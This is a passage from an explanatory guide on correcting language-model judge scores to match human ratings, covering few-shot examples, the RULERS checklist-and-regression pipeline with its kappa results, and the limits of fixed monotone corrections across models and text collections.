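With three human-rated examples in the prompt, the trained sarvam-m judge reached a correlation of 0.184 in Mukherjee and colleagues' medical test. Linear rescaling never reached that level, even with 160 items. But the training may have added little, because the ordinary sarvam-m model also reached 0.184 with examples, up from 0.106 without them. Examples raised the correlation from 0.124 to 0.166 for ordinary Gemma 3, but only from 0.011 to 0.019 for Aya Expanse.

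Although each prompt uses three examples, the researchers chose up to three for each combination of language and quality for the ordinary models, which can require as many as 36 ratings in total. The improvement was also small in absolute terms, since a correlation of 0.184 explains only about 3% of the variance in human ratings.

Examples and corrections address different errors, and a user can combine them. The user should choose the examples before fitting the correction, because changing the examples later may alter the relationship between model and human scores that the correction relies on. The examples should also stay the same for every text. Their scores could pull later scores toward them, as earlier scores in a batch do, and a correction can compensate for that pull only if it is constant. The example texts shouldn't be used to fit or test the correction, since the model has already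 seen their human scores.

### Correcting several scores together

A rule that starts from several numbers for each text can separate two texts that a rule using a single score would have to treat the same. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built the scoring pipeline RULERS on this principle in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*.

A language model turns the human scoring guide into a checklist of 20 items, which stays the same for every text. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes supporting passages where possible, and a program checks that the quotes appear in the text. The marks for each trait, such as organisation or use of evidence, become a trait score. For example, marks of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1 on five items total 6 of 10 possible points, which converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

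The correction first uses a regression to predict the human score from the trait scores, their squares and their products, with a penalty on large weights. The regression can change the order of the texts by weighting some traits more heavily, but it tends to compress the spread of the scores. Quantile matching then restores the spread by adjusting the predictions to match the distribution of human scores.

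To test how much of the benefit came from the correction alone, Hong and colleagues also applied it to scores from a plain prompt. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with 200 reference items, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements in proportion to their squared size.

| Texts | Plain prompt | Plain prompt, corrected | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
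| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| English learners' essays | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Sentences generated from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The correction alone added between 0.04 and 0.11. The checklist and its trait scores added considerably more for the two kinds of essay. The gain of 0.03 for summaries is uncertain because it is about the size of the standard errors.

The larger correction also needs more reference items because it has more terms to fit: four trait scores, with their squares and pairwise products, give 14. For summaries, the full pipeline scored 0.281 with 50 items and 0.339 with 100, below the corrected plain prompt's 0.362 and 0.374. The corrected plain prompt hardly improved beyond 100 items on any of the four tasks.

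A checklist for anger might cover insults, threats, accusations and emphatic punctuation, but an angry but coldly polite complaint could score 0 on every item. Anger may depend more on the whole text than essay quality does, and Hong and colleagues didn't test emotions.

### What a fixed rule leaves in place

Most corrections use only a single score, so they keep any ties between scores. Two emails that the model scores 7 get the same corrected score even if people rate them 3 and 7, as in the opening example. Probability-weighted scores can separate some of these ties before the correction. Subasic and colleagues also tried correcting the model's whole probability distribution instead of its printed score. This brought the scores slightly closer to the human distribution but left the mean error at 0.53.

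A non-decreasing rule can't correct a wrong order. In their tests, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. If a judge rates a sarcastic email as calmer than a blunt one and people disagree, no such rule will rank the sarcastic email above the blunt one. Comparison-based ratings such as Elo may give a better order, but they need their own conversion to a human scale.

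Random variation and context effects also remain after a correction, which can enlarge them. In the opening example, quantile matching converts 7 to 3.5 and 8 to 6, so a one-point change between two batches becomes 2.5 points. It makes sense to reduce this variation first, by averaging runs or scoring each text separately, and to score the reference items exactly the same way as the new texts.

A correction fitted to one model may be wrong for another. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges on yes-or-no criteria that doctors had already assessed. The doctors counted 77% of the criteria as met. GPT-5's figure was nearly 19 percentage points lower, while the largest open models counted too many as met. Applying GPT-5's upward correction to those open models would have increased their error.

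When a judge's scores are noisy, the best estimate of the human rating for a text scored 7 also depends on how common anger is in the collection. A 7 is more likely to be an overestimate among mostly friendly emails than among complaints. Reference items should therefore come from the same kind of text the user wants to score, ideally chosen at random.

The same human ratings can be reused when the model or the prompt changes. The new version scores the same reference items, and refitting takes a fraction of a second. Checking whether the new rule works still requires human ratings of other texts that weren't used in the fitting. A new attribute needs its own ratings.
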